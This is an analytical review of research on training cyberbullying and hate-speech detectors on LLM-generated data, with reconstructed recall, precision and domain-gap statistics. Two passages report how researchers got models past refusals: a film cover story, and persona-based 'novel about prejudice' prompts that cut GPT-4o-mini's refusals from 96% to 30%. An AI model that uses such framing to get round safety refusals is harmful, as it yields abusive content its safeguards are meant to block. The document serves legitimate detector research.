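| Grok-2 | 50.5% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 49.0% | 53.7% |
| *None: flag everything* | 46.5% | 30.3% |
| *None: call everything harmless* | 0% | 69.7% |

All three synthetic-only detectors beat a rule that flags every message, but not by much. The Llama detector's Harm-F1 is 6.9 points higher than the rule's, Grok's is 4.0 higher and GPT-4o's is 2.5 higher, compared with 21.7 for the detector trained on authentic messages. Of the three, only the Llama detector is also more accurate than a rule that calls every message harmless, by 2.2 points.

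Kazemi and colleagues conclude from these results that "training solely on synthetic data cannot replace authentic human-annotated data". That seems right for these three generators. But the table doesn't show what kind of mistakes the detectors make, which matters in practice because a detector that misses half the bullying can have almost the same Harm-F1 as one that keeps alerting parents to harmless chat.

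### Recall and precision behind the scores

The corpus has 2,192 messages, and the experts labelled 664 of them harmful. With these counts, one can calculate recall and precision from accuracy and Harm-F1.

Accuracy gives the number of errors, *E*, which is the sum of missed harmful messages and false alarms. If *C* is the number of harmful messages that the detector catches, the formula for Harm-F1 simplifies to

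Harm-F1 = 2*C* / (2*C* + *E*),

and solving for *C* gives

*C* = Harm-F1 × *E* / (2 × (1 − Harm-F1)).

The Llama detector has an accuracy of 71.9%, so it mislabels 28.1% of the 2,192 messages, or 616. Its Harm-F1 is 0.534, so the number of harmful messages it correctly identifies is *C* = 0.534 × 616 / (2 × 0.466), or about 353. It misses the other 311 of the 664 harmful messages, and its remaining 305 errors are false alarms. Its recall is therefore 353/664, or 53%, and its precision is 353/(353 + 305), or 54%.

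The same steps for the other detectors give:

| Training messages | Harmful messages caught | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 454 | 210 | 213 | 68% | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 | 353 | 311 | 305 | 53% | 54% |
| Grok-2 | 473 | 191 | 736 | 71% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 488 | 176 | 838 | 73% | 37% |
| *None: flag everything* | 664 | 0 | 1,528 | 100% | 30% |

These figures are approximate because the published scores are averages over several runs, and the formula is exact only for a single run. The error can be large if the runs differ a lot. For example, if half the runs flagged everything and the other half flagged nothing, average recall would be 50%, but the formula would give 25%. Averaging Harm-F1 over the ten conversations adds some uncertainty too, since the result isn't the same as one score for all the messages. A difference of two or three points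 between detectors in this table therefore means little, but the difference between 305 and 838 false alarms is too large to be explained by these approximations.

The GPT-4o detector has the highest recall of the four, ahead even of the one trained on the students' own messages, because it flags about 1,326 messages, or 60% of everything the students wrote. It catches 73% of the harmful messages with a precision of 37%. Flagging 60% of the messages at random would catch 60% of the harmful ones with a precision of 30%, so the detector is only slightly able to tell abuse from ordinary chat. It also flags 55% of the harmless messages. The Grok detector flags 71% of the harmful messages and 48% of the harmless ones.

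The Llama detector flags about 30% of the messages, which matches the share that are harmful, but nearly half of the messages it flags are harmless. It flags 53% of the harmful messages and 20% of the harmless ones, compared with 68% and 14% for the authentic detector. So it has learned something about how teenagers insult each other, and might be good enough for a prototype. It is weak protection for a child, because it misses nearly half of the harmful messages, even in conversations about stories covered in its training data.

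### Why one group reached two conclusions

The two tests share a corpus, a detector and three generators, and *SynBullying* also reuses the earlier study's prompt for generating conversations. They differ in their main measure, who labelled the synthetic messages, whether the labeller saw the whole conversation, and how the researchers split the authentic data.

The measure explains most of the disagreement. The counts above are enough to calculate macro-F1 for the test on whole conversations, which puts both tests on the same scale:

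| Training messages | Macro-F1, 439-message test | Macro-F1, whole-conversation test (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 77% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 | 67% | 67% |
| Grok-2 | 54% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 53% |

The detectors trained on authentic messages and on Llama's messages scored almost the same both times. The generators also ranked in the same order, with Llama first, Grok-2 second and GPT-4o last.

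*Synthetic vs. Gold* does not report Harm-F1, but it can be estimated from the paper's accuracy and macro-F1. Those two scores imply that the authentic detector caught about 82 of the 133 harmful messages and raised 30 false alarms, while the Llama detector caught about 53 and raised 26. Harm-F1 is therefore roughly 67% for the authentic detector and 50% for the Llama detector. The 17-point gap is, if anything, slightly wider than the 15 points in *SynBullying*. Kazemi and colleagues probably would not have called the two kinds of training close if they had used Harm-F1 as their main measure.

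Accuracy makes the gap look small because it spreads the extra misses over the whole test set. The Llama detector misses about 29 more harmful messages than the authentic one and raises about four fewer false alarms. Overall, it makes about 25 more errors, which is 5.7% of the 439 test messages. But the 29 extra misses are 22% of all the harmful messages.

Keeping whole conversations apart should make the test harder for the authentic detector, but its accuracy dropped only from 81.5% to 80.7%. Nine of the ten conversations together contain more messages than the earlier training set did, which may have partly offset the difficulty. The authentic detector's lead over the synthetic ones doesn't depend on training on messages from the same conversations as the test messages.

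In September 2026, four months after *SynBullying* appeared at LREC, Kazemi and colleagues again cited the earlier study as evidence that detectors trained on synthetic data can perform close to those trained on authentic data. On its own, that citation gives a more favourable picture than the group's later results support.

### The GPT-4o detector's change of behaviour

Some differences between the two tests' results remain even when they are put on the same scale. The next table compares how often each detector flagged harmful and harmless messages in each test. All the figures are reconstructed, and the Grok figures for the 439-message test are the least certain because Grok's runs varied so much.

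| Training messages | 439-message test: harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Whole-conversation test: harmful flagged | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 62% | 10% | 68% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 | 40% | 9% | 53% | 20% |
| Grok-2 | 72% | 54% | 71% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 1% | 73% | 55% |

The Grok detector flagged too much both times. The GPT-4o detector went from flagging almost nothing to flagging most of what the students wrote, and it performed poorly both times. Users might take months to notice that a detector that rarely flags anything isn't working, but if it sent constant alerts, they would probably switch it off within a day.

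The same version of GPT-4o wrote the training conversations for both tests from the same prompt, so the generator can't explain the difference. The labelling is a more likely explanation. In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, the labeller saw each message separately, and many of GPT-4o's messages are so mild that they look harmless on their own. If the labeller marked most of them harmless, the detector would have learned to flag nothing, because that was nearly always the correct answer in training.

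For *SynBullying*, a later version of GPT-4o labelled the same kind of messages with the whole conversation in view. The labelling instructions in Kazemi and colleagues' appendix give "Ahah, you're right!" as an example of encouraging harassment, and count "Wow, you're such a genius", with a laughing emoji, as an insult. Those labels make sense in the context of the conversation, but the detector still reads one message at a time. It learns that friendly phrases are often harmful, but not what made them harmful, so it may flag them wherever they appear.

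The Llama detector also flagged more messages in the later test, which would fit the idea that labels given in context encourage flagging. But the authentic detector also flagged slightly more, even though experts had labelled its training messages both times, so some of the shift must come from other changes, such as the new split or the size of the training sets. The training sets for *SynBullying* also had a different mix of cases, with much more of the homework story.

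Researchers could separate these explanations by having the same version of GPT-4o label each of the 4,770 GPT-4o messages in SynBullying in isolation, then retraining the detector. If the detector stopped flagging messages as bullying, the labelling would be the cause. Until someone does this, neither test alone is a reliable guide to how a detector trained on GPT-4o's messages will fail.

### Evidence from other groups

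Both tests come from the same group and use the same ten conversations, so they can't confirm each other as two independent studies could. Cyberbullying research done outside Dublin mostly addresses related questions.

The study closest to this question is *Bias and Cyberbullying Detection and Data Generation Using Transformer Artificial Intelligence Models*, by Kumar, Huang and colleagues (2024) from Kean University in New Jersey. They trained their detectors on authentic tweets. They also had chatbots including ChatGPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Pi write bullying messages, sometimes getting around refusals with a cover story, such as a film about two former friends who argue by phone. They used these messages to study bias and to compare synthetic text with authentic text. This design can measure how well detectors trained on authentic messages recognise synthetic ones, but a developer without authentic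 data needs to know the reverse.

Kumar and colleagues came a little closer to testing this in a preliminary experiment. They trained five simple classifiers only on lists of offensive words, without any real messages, and reached an accuracy of about 60%. Guessing would yield 50%, because the data had equal numbers of bullying and harmless tweets. Accuracy rose to between 76% and 81% when they switched to features extracted from the tweets themselves, such as sentiment scores.

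Their material also differs from the messages that child-protection software has to recognise, which teenagers write to each other in places such as a class group chat. The tweets are public posts, sorted by whether the abuse concerns age, ethnicity, gender, religion or something else. The analysis concentrates on age, and one of the suggested prompts asks for a message in which a teenager bullies an elderly person.

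A proper replication would train on synthetic conversations and test on a different set of messages by young people. Synthetic conversations are already available, since Kazemi and colleagues have released SynBullying publicly. They also cite a French corpus of online aggression that Ollagnier and colleagues collected in 2022 through a role-playing game, which could provide a second test if someone generated matching French conversations. The replication would also benefit from newer generators, which may imitate teenagers more convincingly or soften the abuse even further. Both existing tests used versions of GPT-4o and Grok-2 from February 2025, and Llama 3.3 from 2024.

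## Does synthetic-only training work better for hate speech?

Synthetic-only training has worked better for hate speech than for cyberbullying. The best evidence comes from *PersonaHate* by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), which presents a training set of 67,452 synthetic messages. Detectors trained only on these messages recognise hate speech written by people about as well as some established detectors trained on human data. But the tests excluded messages that are rude without being hateful, which are among the hardest to classify, and the comparison with human data was less demanding than in the Dublin studies.

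### Earlier attempts

Before ChatGPT existed, Tomer Wullach, Amir Adler and Einat Minkov generated hate speech to train detectors in *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021). They did this because the human datasets they worked with had only 1,000 to 6,000 hateful messages each. The change in F1 ranged from a 0.7% loss to a 7% gain, depending on the dataset.

Results since then have been mixed. In 2024, Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz compared original, mixed and synthetic-only training on their six toxicity datasets. The synthetic messages improved detection of condescending language but not of hate speech. Their generators had learned from real messages, so imitating real examples was not enough to make synthetic hate speech useful for training.

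In *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation*, Khullar, Nkemelu and colleagues (2023) worked on Hindi and Vietnamese, for which little labelled hate speech exists. They translated hateful English posts, either unchanged or with the targets replaced by groups and people attacked locally. They also gave BLOOM, a multilingual language model, five real posts and had it write a sixth. Their abstract reports that a detector trained on synthetic data can match or beat one trained on the real posts available. However, every training set also contained 100 real hateful posts and 450 real harmless ones, so the study tested augmentation rather than synthetic-only training.

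The gains were also small. In Hindi, 350 posts with swapped targets raised macro-F1 from 84.5% to 86.0%, and 50 extra real posts raised it almost as much, to 85.8%. In Vietnamese, 50 extra real posts raised macro-F1 from 64.3% to 66.6%, while no number of synthetic posts raised it above 64.5%. On a second Hindi dataset from another source, the detector trained without synthetic posts scored 50.8%, about what random flagging would get. Adding posts with swapped targets lowered its score to as little as 41.7%.

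Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024) tested synthetic-only training in *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*, but their method requires a set of labelled posts to start from. They used three language models to paraphrase 30,132 posts from Measuring Hate Speech (MHS), a human-labelled collection from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, and gave each paraphrase the label of its original. On other MHS posts, a detector trained on the originals scored a Harm-F1 of 71.8%, while detectors trained on the paraphrases scored between 67.0% and 68.6%.

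On tweets from a different dataset, about topics such as Covid-19 and the 2020 US election, detectors trained on the paraphrases scored a macro-F1 of 67.5% to 68.7%, against 50.7% for training on the original posts. The latter is barely better than random flagging, which would get about 50%. The paraphrases may have helped because they were milder. When Casula and colleagues ran a detector trained on the originals over the paraphrased hateful posts, it classified roughly nine in ten as not hateful. A detector trained on such examples will probably flag milder wording.

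### How PersonaHate is made

Zhang and colleagues tried to make the synthetic messages sound as if many different people had written them. They began with posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, a forum known for extreme politics, and kept those longer than 500 characters that Perspective API scored high for attacks on identity. They then had GPT-4o describe the kind of person who would write each post. The published examples range from an aggressive poster who despises Americans to a television viewer annoyed that a male hero keeps deferring to women.

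After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 257,473 of these hateful personas. They added 200,000 general ones from PersonaHub, an existing collection covering many occupations and backgrounds. They then chose 2,285 personas from the combined pool by repeatedly picking the one least like those already chosen.

They then combined each of the 2,285 personas with 34 target groups, such as Muslims, women, refugees and people with hearing impairments, and asked for both a positive and a negative view of each group. They sent the resulting 155,380 requests to each of eight language models. In each request, they told the model to act as a creative writer working on a novel about prejudice and to write two or three sentences in which the character gives a private, unfiltered opinion of the group.

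The models refused less often when a request included a persona. GPT-4o-mini refused 96% of direct requests but only 30% of those with a persona, while Claude 3 Haiku's refusals fell from 100% to 88%. The personas also made GPT-4o-mini's messages more varied. The average distance in meaning between two messages rose from 0.42 to 0.58, on a scale where 0 means identical.

The method needs a large supply of real hateful posts to infer personas from, even though no 4chan post enters the training data. A public forum provides such posts for hate speech, but the Dublin group had no comparable archive of children's chats.

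### What each generator contributed

The generators differed enormously in how much usable hate speech they produced. The last column combines the two before it:

| Generator | Requests fulfilled | Output judged hateful | Hateful messages per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 18.7% | 186 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 89.7% | 15.3% | 137 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.9% | 15.1% | 119 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 67.1% | 17.5% | 117 |
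| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 71.4% | 15.2% | 109 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.5% | 3.6% | 25 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 20.1% | 3.9% | 8 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 12.3% | 4.3% | 5 |

Half the requests were for positive views, so even a generator that fulfilled every request would probably not get far above 50% hateful output. Llama produced about 35 times as many hateful messages per request as Claude. GPT-4o-mini fulfilled most of its requests, but very little of what it wrote was hateful. GPT-4o's conversations about bullying were similarly mild. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, also concludes that synthetic abuse tends to reflect each model's safety limits, including a lower likelihood of writing certain kinds of harm.

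The three commercial models wrote 20% of PersonaHate's 791,283 usable messages but only about 5% of the hateful ones. Five small open models wrote most of the hateful messages, and Llama alone wrote a quarter of them. If messages in GPT-4o-mini's style are nearly always harmless in the training data, a detector may learn to treat the style itself as a sign that a message is harmless.

In a separate analysis of GPT-4o-mini's output, messages from the 4chan personas were hateful about three times as often as those from the general personas (21.3% against 6.8%), while the general personas used a wider vocabulary. Both rates are higher than the 3.6% in the table, so the researchers must have counted hateful messages differently in this analysis, and only the ratio between the two rates is informative.

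The whole process was cheap. Generation cost about $120 in fees plus some 40 hours on a graphics processor, although labelling added further fees.

### Labels from a vote of six

Four language models and two moderation tools labelled every message, and a message counts as hateful if at least four of the six labelled it hateful. Zhang and colleagues chose this threshold by testing the six on HateXplain, a human-labelled dataset of posts from Twitter and Gab, which they later also used to test their detectors. The overlap gives their detectors only a slight advantage on HateXplain, because the researchers used the human labels just to choose between four thresholds.

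About 14% of the messages were hateful by this rule. For the training set, the researchers took up to 1,000 hateful messages about each group and an equal number of harmless ones. Only atheists and heterosexuals had fewer than 1,000 hateful messages about them, so the training set had 33,726 messages of each kind.

Zhang and colleagues checked the labels on synthetic messages, which SynBullying did not do. Three people labelled 400 of them, chosen to include many on which the judges had disagreed. The judges' vote matched the human majority 87.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.727. The average kappa between pairs of people was only 0.411. A majority of three is steadier than any one annotator and therefore easier to agree with, so the higher kappa doesn't mean that the vote is more reliable than a person.

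All three people agreed on 281 of the 400 messages, and the vote matched them on 276 of these (98%). On the other 119, the vote matched the majority of the three on about 72 (61%). The labels are therefore very good for clear hate speech and clearly harmless text, but not much better than chance for the rest. A message with two or three of the six votes for hate is labelled harmless, so a detector trained on these labels should learn a narrow definition of hate.

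The same kind of check showed that the messages are fairly convincing. People took 59.0% of the PersonaHate messages for human writing, compared with 77.5% of real HateXplain posts.

### How well the detectors transfer

Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on four datasets. One is machine-written: HateBenchSet, 7,838 messages that Xinyue Shen and colleagues assembled for *HateBench* (2025) to find out whether detectors can recognise hate speech from language models. The three human-written ones are HateXplain, MHS and a set of tweets collected by Thomas Davidson and colleagues in 2017. The table gives Harm-F1 in per cent, with an added average for the human-written sets and an estimate for the rule that flags everything:

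| Detector | HateBenchSet | HateXplain | Davidson | MHS | Human-written average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained on PersonaHate only* | | | | | |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 88.9 | 71.3 | 78.8 | 70.9 | 73.7 |
| RoBERTa | 87.1 | 66.7 | 74.7 | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| BERT | 86.9 | 64.5 | 74.3 | 67.8 | 68.9 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 86.8 | 57.3 | 59.7 | 61.8 | 59.6 |
| *Trained on human data* | | | | | |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7 | 71.7 | 90.8 | 68.8 | 77.1 |
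| LFTW-RoBERTa | 79.4 | 72.4 | 82.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| Detoxify-BERT | 75.4 | 63.5 | 73.6 | 71.8 | 69.6 |
| *Large models used directly* | | | | | |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 87.8 | 84.4 | 82.5 | 68.5 | 78.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.1 | 79.1 | 83.9 | 72.3 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.2 | 79.3 | 80.4 | 70.1 | 76.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 65.8 | 75.2 |
| *None: flag everything* | 63 | 61 | 41 | 41 | 47 |

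The last row is based on assumed shares of hateful messages of 46%, 43%, 26% and 26%. The figure for MHS comes from Casula and colleagues, who may have separated hateful from harmless messages differently.

DeBERTa-v3, a newer relative of BERT with 184 million parameters, did best of the detectors trained on PersonaHate. On human-written messages, it matched LFTW-RoBERTa, which was trained on messages people wrote to fool detectors. It scored 3.4 points lower than Cardiff-RoBERTa, which was trained on 13 human datasets. Those probably included some of the test sets, which would explain Cardiff-RoBERTa's 90.8% on the Davidson tweets.

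BERT's results can be compared more closely with the cyberbullying studies, because the Dublin group also used BERT. Trained on PersonaHate, BERT averaged 68.9% on human-written messages, compared with 69.6% for Detoxify-BERT, which was trained on human comments labelled for toxicity. The gap was much larger in the whole-conversation test on bullying, where the best synthetic-only detector scored 15 points below the one trained on authentic data.

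But the two comparisons are not equally demanding. The authentic bullying detector was trained on the same role-play corpus that the test conversations came from, whereas Detoxify-BERT, like the synthetic-only detectors, was trained on one kind of data and tested on another. That can lower accuracy even when both datasets are human. For MHS, a rough equivalent of the Dublin baseline is the 71.8% that Casula and colleagues achieved with a detector trained on human-labelled MHS posts. DeBERTa-v3's 70.9% is very close, which suggests parity but doesn't prove it, because the two studies may have used different cut-offs for hate.

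The results on HateXplain are less favourable. Flagging every post would score about 61%, and DeBERTa-v3 beats that by 10 points and BERT by only 4, while XLM-RoBERTa falls below it. These detectors don't flag everything, since their average accuracy over the four tests is between 73% and 79%. But the large models score between 79% and 84% on the same posts, so the posts contain plenty of cues that the small detectors didn't learn to use from PersonaHate.

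HateBenchSet, the machine-written benchmark, makes synthetic-only training look better than it is. All four detectors trained on PersonaHate score between 86.8% and 88.9% on it, although their averages on human-written messages differ by as much as 14 points. They score 15 to 27 points lower on human-written messages than on HateBenchSet, whereas the three detectors trained on human data score about 6 points lower. HateBenchSet covers the same 34 groups as PersonaHate, and language models wrote both, so a high score partly reflects the similarity between the test messages and the training data. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 77.5% for DeBERTa-v3, which falls to 73.7% without HateBenchSet.

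The benchmark affects another result in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues trained existing detectors further on PersonaHate and found that all of them improved. LFTW-RoBERTa's average over the four tests, for example, rose from 75.2% to 77.3%. But on human-written messages, LFTW-RoBERTa's average stayed at 73.8%, Cardiff-RoBERTa's fell from 77.1% to 76.3%, and only Detoxify-BERT improved, by 2 points.

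Large models used directly were still somewhat better on average, and Llama-3.1-70B beat DeBERTa-v3 on every test. But the small detector was much faster, handling 520 messages a second on one graphics processor, 96 times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 handled over the internet with 16 simultaneous requests.

### Does variety matter, or only size?

PersonaHate is many times larger than the synthetic bullying sets, so its better results might simply reflect the amount of training data. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training DeBERTa-v3 on smaller selections with fewer generators or fewer target groups. The paper's text and tables disagree on some of the averages, and these figures follow the tables:

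| Training messages | Generators | Target groups | Harm-F1, all four tests | Harm-F1, human-written tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 64.5% | 58.1% |
| 2,000 | 8 | 1 | 70.8% | 65.9% |
| 2,000 | 8 | 34 | 72.6% | 67.7% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5 | 72.4% | 67.3% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 34 | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| 10,000 | 8 | 5 | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| 20,000 | 8 | 10 | 74.3% | 69.3% |
| 34,000 | 8 | 17 | 75.6% | 71.2% |
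| 51,000 | 1 | 34 | 76.5% | 72.6% |
| 67,000 | 8 | 34 | 77.6% | 73.6% |

Using eight generators instead of one raised the average score across the four tests by 6.3 points with 2,000 messages and by 4.0 points with 10,000. Covering more target groups raised it by only 1.8 points with 2,000 messages and 2.3 points with 10,000. The paper reports a much larger gain from covering more groups, 10.2 points, but that figure compares 2,000 messages about one group with 10,000 messages about 34, so it also includes the effect of adding more messages.

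Adding groups didn't always help. The detector trained on 10,000 messages about five groups did better than those trained on 20,000 messages about ten groups or 34,000 about 17. The choice of groups may matter, or results may vary more between training runs than the averages suggest.

With all eight generators and all 34 groups, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 67,000 messages added only 5 points. At 51,000 messages, detectors trained on one generator's output did nearly as well as those trained on output from all eight, so using several generators helps most when there is little data.

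The smallest and least varied selection transferred worst. It reached only 48.5% on the Davidson tweets, compared with about 41% for flagging every tweet. This selection is also the most like the Dublin training sets, which were small and came from one generator each. So hate speech detectors also transfer poorly when their synthetic training data is small and uniform.

Research on a related task supports the same explanation. In *So let's replace this phrase with insult…*, Pletenev and colleagues (2025) trained models to rewrite toxic messages politely. They took toxic examples from versions of Llama 3 and Qwen that they had altered to be more likely to write insults. Models trained on these examples scored up to 30% lower than models trained on human examples, which the researchers attributed to the generators having repeated a small set of insults.

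Zhang and colleagues didn't compare a detector trained on messages written with personas to one trained on messages written without them. They showed that personas make the text more varied, but not that this makes detectors better. They also don't say which model wrote the messages in the single-generator selections. The omission matters because, in the cyberbullying studies, the choice between Llama and GPT-4o determined whether the detector was weak or nearly useless.

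### Adapting to new targets

Hate speech changes with the news, and synthetic messages are much quicker to produce than human-labelled ones. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 messages on six topics that had become prominent after many existing datasets were made: hostility towards Asians, towards older people, and over people's choices about masks and vaccines, as well as the Capitol riot and the war between Russia and Ukraine. They trained existing models further on these messages and tested the result on real posts.

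Training on about 90 messages per topic improved LFTW-RoBERTa from 63.2% to 69.9%, Cardiff-RoBERTa from 61.1% to 72.7%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 61.0% to 76.7%. The best large model without such training, GPT-4o-mini, scored 69.8%.

Only the result for Llama comes close to synthetic-only training, because the first two detectors had already learned from human hate speech. With 8 billion parameters, Llama is too large for uses that call for a small detector. The new topics also may not explain all of the improvement. Another 540 messages about the original 34 groups might have produced some of it, but the researchers didn't test this.

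The comparison with large models is doubtful for another reason. The paper reports that Gemini-2.5-Flash caught only 3% of the hateful posts about masks. With 3% recall, Harm-F1 can't exceed 6%, yet the table gives it 28.2%, so the researchers must have calculated the two figures differently. The definition of hate speech they gave their judges covers race, religion, gender and similar characteristics, but not mask-wearing. If Gemini worked from the same definition, its low recall may show only that it followed the instructions.

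### What the tests leave out

Before testing, Zhang and colleagues removed every message that annotators had labelled "offensive" rather than hateful. In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Wullach, Adler and Minkov had also kept only hateful and non-hateful messages so they could move detectors between datasets with different categories. This makes datasets easier to compare but removes the messages most easily confused with hate speech, such as those full of swearing or personal insults.

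The effect is largest for the Davidson tweets. The researchers removed 77% of them, reducing the dataset from 24,783 tweets to 5,593. About a quarter of the remaining tweets are hateful, compared with 6% of the full set.

By a rough calculation, including the removed tweets could lower DeBERTa-v3's Harm-F1 from 78.8% to 47%. The calculation assumes that its precision and recall on the remaining tweets are both 78.8%, so it catches 1,127 of the 1,430 hateful tweets, misses 303 and raises 303 false alarms. It also assumes that the model would flag one in ten of the 19,190 removed tweets, which would add 1,919 false alarms. The true Harm-F1 could be higher or lower than 47%, because no one has published how often the model flags such tweets.

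All the detectors in the comparison were scored on the same reduced tests, so their ranking may well be the same on the full tests. But the scores are weak evidence of how well a detector would handle ordinary online rudeness. That is a serious omission for a detector on a child's phone, since teenagers often swear at their friends. The role-play corpus contains such messages, and the Dublin group removed none of them, so some of the gap between the cyberbullying and hate speech results probably comes from the tests.

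### Why the results are better than for cyberbullying

Besides the tests, the tasks themselves differ. A hateful post usually makes its target clear because it has to refer to a group, such as Muslims, women or refugees, by name or by a familiar code. A detector that reads one message at a time therefore often has all the information it needs, whereas a message in a quarrel among classmates may call its target only "you" or "him". The generators were also presumably trained on far more public hate speech than private chats between thirteen-year-olds, so hate speech should be easier for them to imitate.

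But hate speech isn't simply easier for people to label. PersonaHate's annotators agreed with each other less than the people who labelled the homework case in the role-play corpus, although the PersonaHate sample deliberately included many doubtful messages.

Several other differences could explain the better results, and researchers have tested only some of them:

| Difference | Cyberbullying studies | PersonaHate | Evidence on its effect |
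|---|---|---|---|
| Training messages | 1,753 to 4,770 | 67,452 | Moderate: 5 points from 2,000 to 67,000 |
| Generators per training set | one | eight | 4 to 6 points at equal size |
| Subjects | four stories | 34 target groups | about 2 points at equal size |
| Voices | one model plays eleven teenagers | 2,285 personas | more varied text; effect on detectors untested |
| Labels | one language model | vote of six judges | untested |
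| Share of harmful messages | not balanced | half | untested |
| Detector | BERT | DeBERTa-v3 did best | about 5 points on human-written messages |
| Task | quarrels in a class chat | single statements about groups | untested |

The evidence is strongest that the number of generators matters, at least with small training sets. The balance between harmful and harmless messages deserves more attention. A shortage of harmful examples may have taught the GPT-4o detector in *Synthetic vs. Gold* to flag almost nothing. In PersonaHate, half the messages are hateful by design, so a detector that flagged almost nothing would get about half of them wrong. The size and variety experiments used the same balance in every selection, so they can't show how much it contributed.

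These tests all concern hate speech, and the effects could differ for bullying. As an easy first test, researchers could draw 3,300 messages from SynBullying's three generators combined, half of them harmful, and compare a detector trained on them with one trained on the 3,300 messages by Llama alone. If the mixed set did no better, the nature of bullying conversations would become a more likely explanation than the lack of variety.

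## How do synthetic bullying conversations differ from those teenagers write?

Synthetic bullying conversations have the right characters and quarrel, but the characters don't talk much like teenagers. They joke less, say "you" less often and stick more rigidly to their roles. Two of the three generators also produced the wrong amount of open abuse. Toxic messages were a tenth as common in GPT-4o's conversations as in authentic ones, and twice as common in Grok-2's. Such measurable differences between the messages a detector is trained on and those it has to classify are called the domain gap.

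Most of the measurements come from two papers by Kazemi and colleagues that compare the SynBullying conversations with the role-play corpus. *SynBullying* mainly compares wording, while *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* also compares how each role behaves and how human readers rate the conversations. Both papers use the same ten acted conversations as their reference, so they don't measure how synthetic conversations differ from teenagers' chats in general.

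### Length and vocabulary

| | Students | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Grok-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 8.3 | 9.3 | 15.8 | 16.5 |
| Total words (approximate) | 18,300 | 44,400 | 52,100 | 65,400 |
| Different words | 2,665 | 3,316 | 2,962 | 2,844 |
| Variety (MTLD) | 56.3 | 75.5 | 51.6 | 51.7 |

The word counts include punctuation marks and other symbols. Llama's and Grok's messages are about twice as long as the students', probably because people in a busy group chat type in fragments, while models tend to write full sentences for each character.

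MTLD measures roughly how many words a text runs on average before its vocabulary becomes repetitive. By this measure, GPT-4o's writing is more varied than the students', and Llama's and Grok's is slightly less varied. But MTLD looks at short stretches of text, so it can miss repetition from one conversation to the next. Grok wrote 3.6 times as much text as the students but used only 7% more different words. Longer texts repeat more words, but people writing that much would probably have used well over 7% more different words. Grok seems to vary its words within a passage about as much as the students did, but reuse the same words across conversations.

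Kazemi and colleagues rank Llama closest to the students in message length and vocabulary. Their numbers don't really support this, since GPT-4o is much closer in length and Grok is slightly closer in variety of vocabulary.

### Swearing and toxicity

| | Students | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Grok-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swear words per 100 words | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 1.36 |
| Swear words per 100 messages | 6.5 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 22.5 |
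| Toxic messages | 19.2% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 39.8% |
| Harmful messages, by GPT-4o's labels | 36.4% | 34.5% | 38.6% | 53.6% |
| Messages with a neutral tone | 44.8% | 33.9% | 17.6% | 14.9% |

The second row multiplies the published swearing rate by the average message length. The resulting rate per message better reflects the input to a detector that classifies one message at a time. Grok's rate is 1.7 times the students' per word and 3.5 times per message. Llama's is a third of the students' per word and nearly two-thirds per message.

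The request told every generator to use profanity and strong language, which may explain part of Grok's excess but makes GPT-4o's mildness more surprising.

The toxicity figures come from ToxicBERT, a small classifier that scores how offensive a message is from 0 to 1. Kazemi and colleagues counted a message as toxic if it scored at least 0.5. By this measure, Llama's share of toxic messages is fairly close to the students', while Grok's is far too high and GPT-4o's far too low.

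GPT-4o's conversations nonetheless contain almost the same share of harmful messages as the students'. At least 94% of its harmful messages weren't toxic, compared with at least 47% of the students'. These minimums assume that every toxic message was also harmful. GPT-4o may write bullying that hurts without rude words, or it may label too many of its own mild messages as harmful. Both could be true, and the human ratings below give some support to the second explanation.

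Neutral messages are also less common in the synthetic conversations. A standard word-based tool found no emotional tone in nearly half of the students' messages, compared with about one in six of those from Llama or Grok. Length probably explains part of the difference, since a longer message is more likely to contain an emotional word. But the models also seem to leave out much of the small talk between insults.

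### The same shape in different amounts

Kazemi and colleagues summarise many of their comparisons with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JSD, which measures how far apart two distributions are. A distribution here is a set of shares that add up to 100%, such as the shares of harmful and harmless messages. If one corpus has shares *p*ᵢ and the other *q*ᵢ, their averages are *m*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ)/2, and

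JSD = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ).

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) for distributions that don't overlap at all.

For example, 36.4% of the students' messages and 53.6% of Grok's are harmful, so the average is 45.0% harmful and 55.0% harmless. The students' sum is 0.364 × ln(0.364/0.450) + 0.636 × ln(0.636/0.550), or about 0.015. Grok's sum is also about 0.015, so the JSD, which is the average of the two sums, is about 0.015.

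A Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of 0.01 or 0.02, on a scale that runs to 0.693, is weak evidence that two corpora are alike. The JSD between Grok's messages and the students' is only 0.015, but Grok's share of harmful messages is nearly 50% higher.

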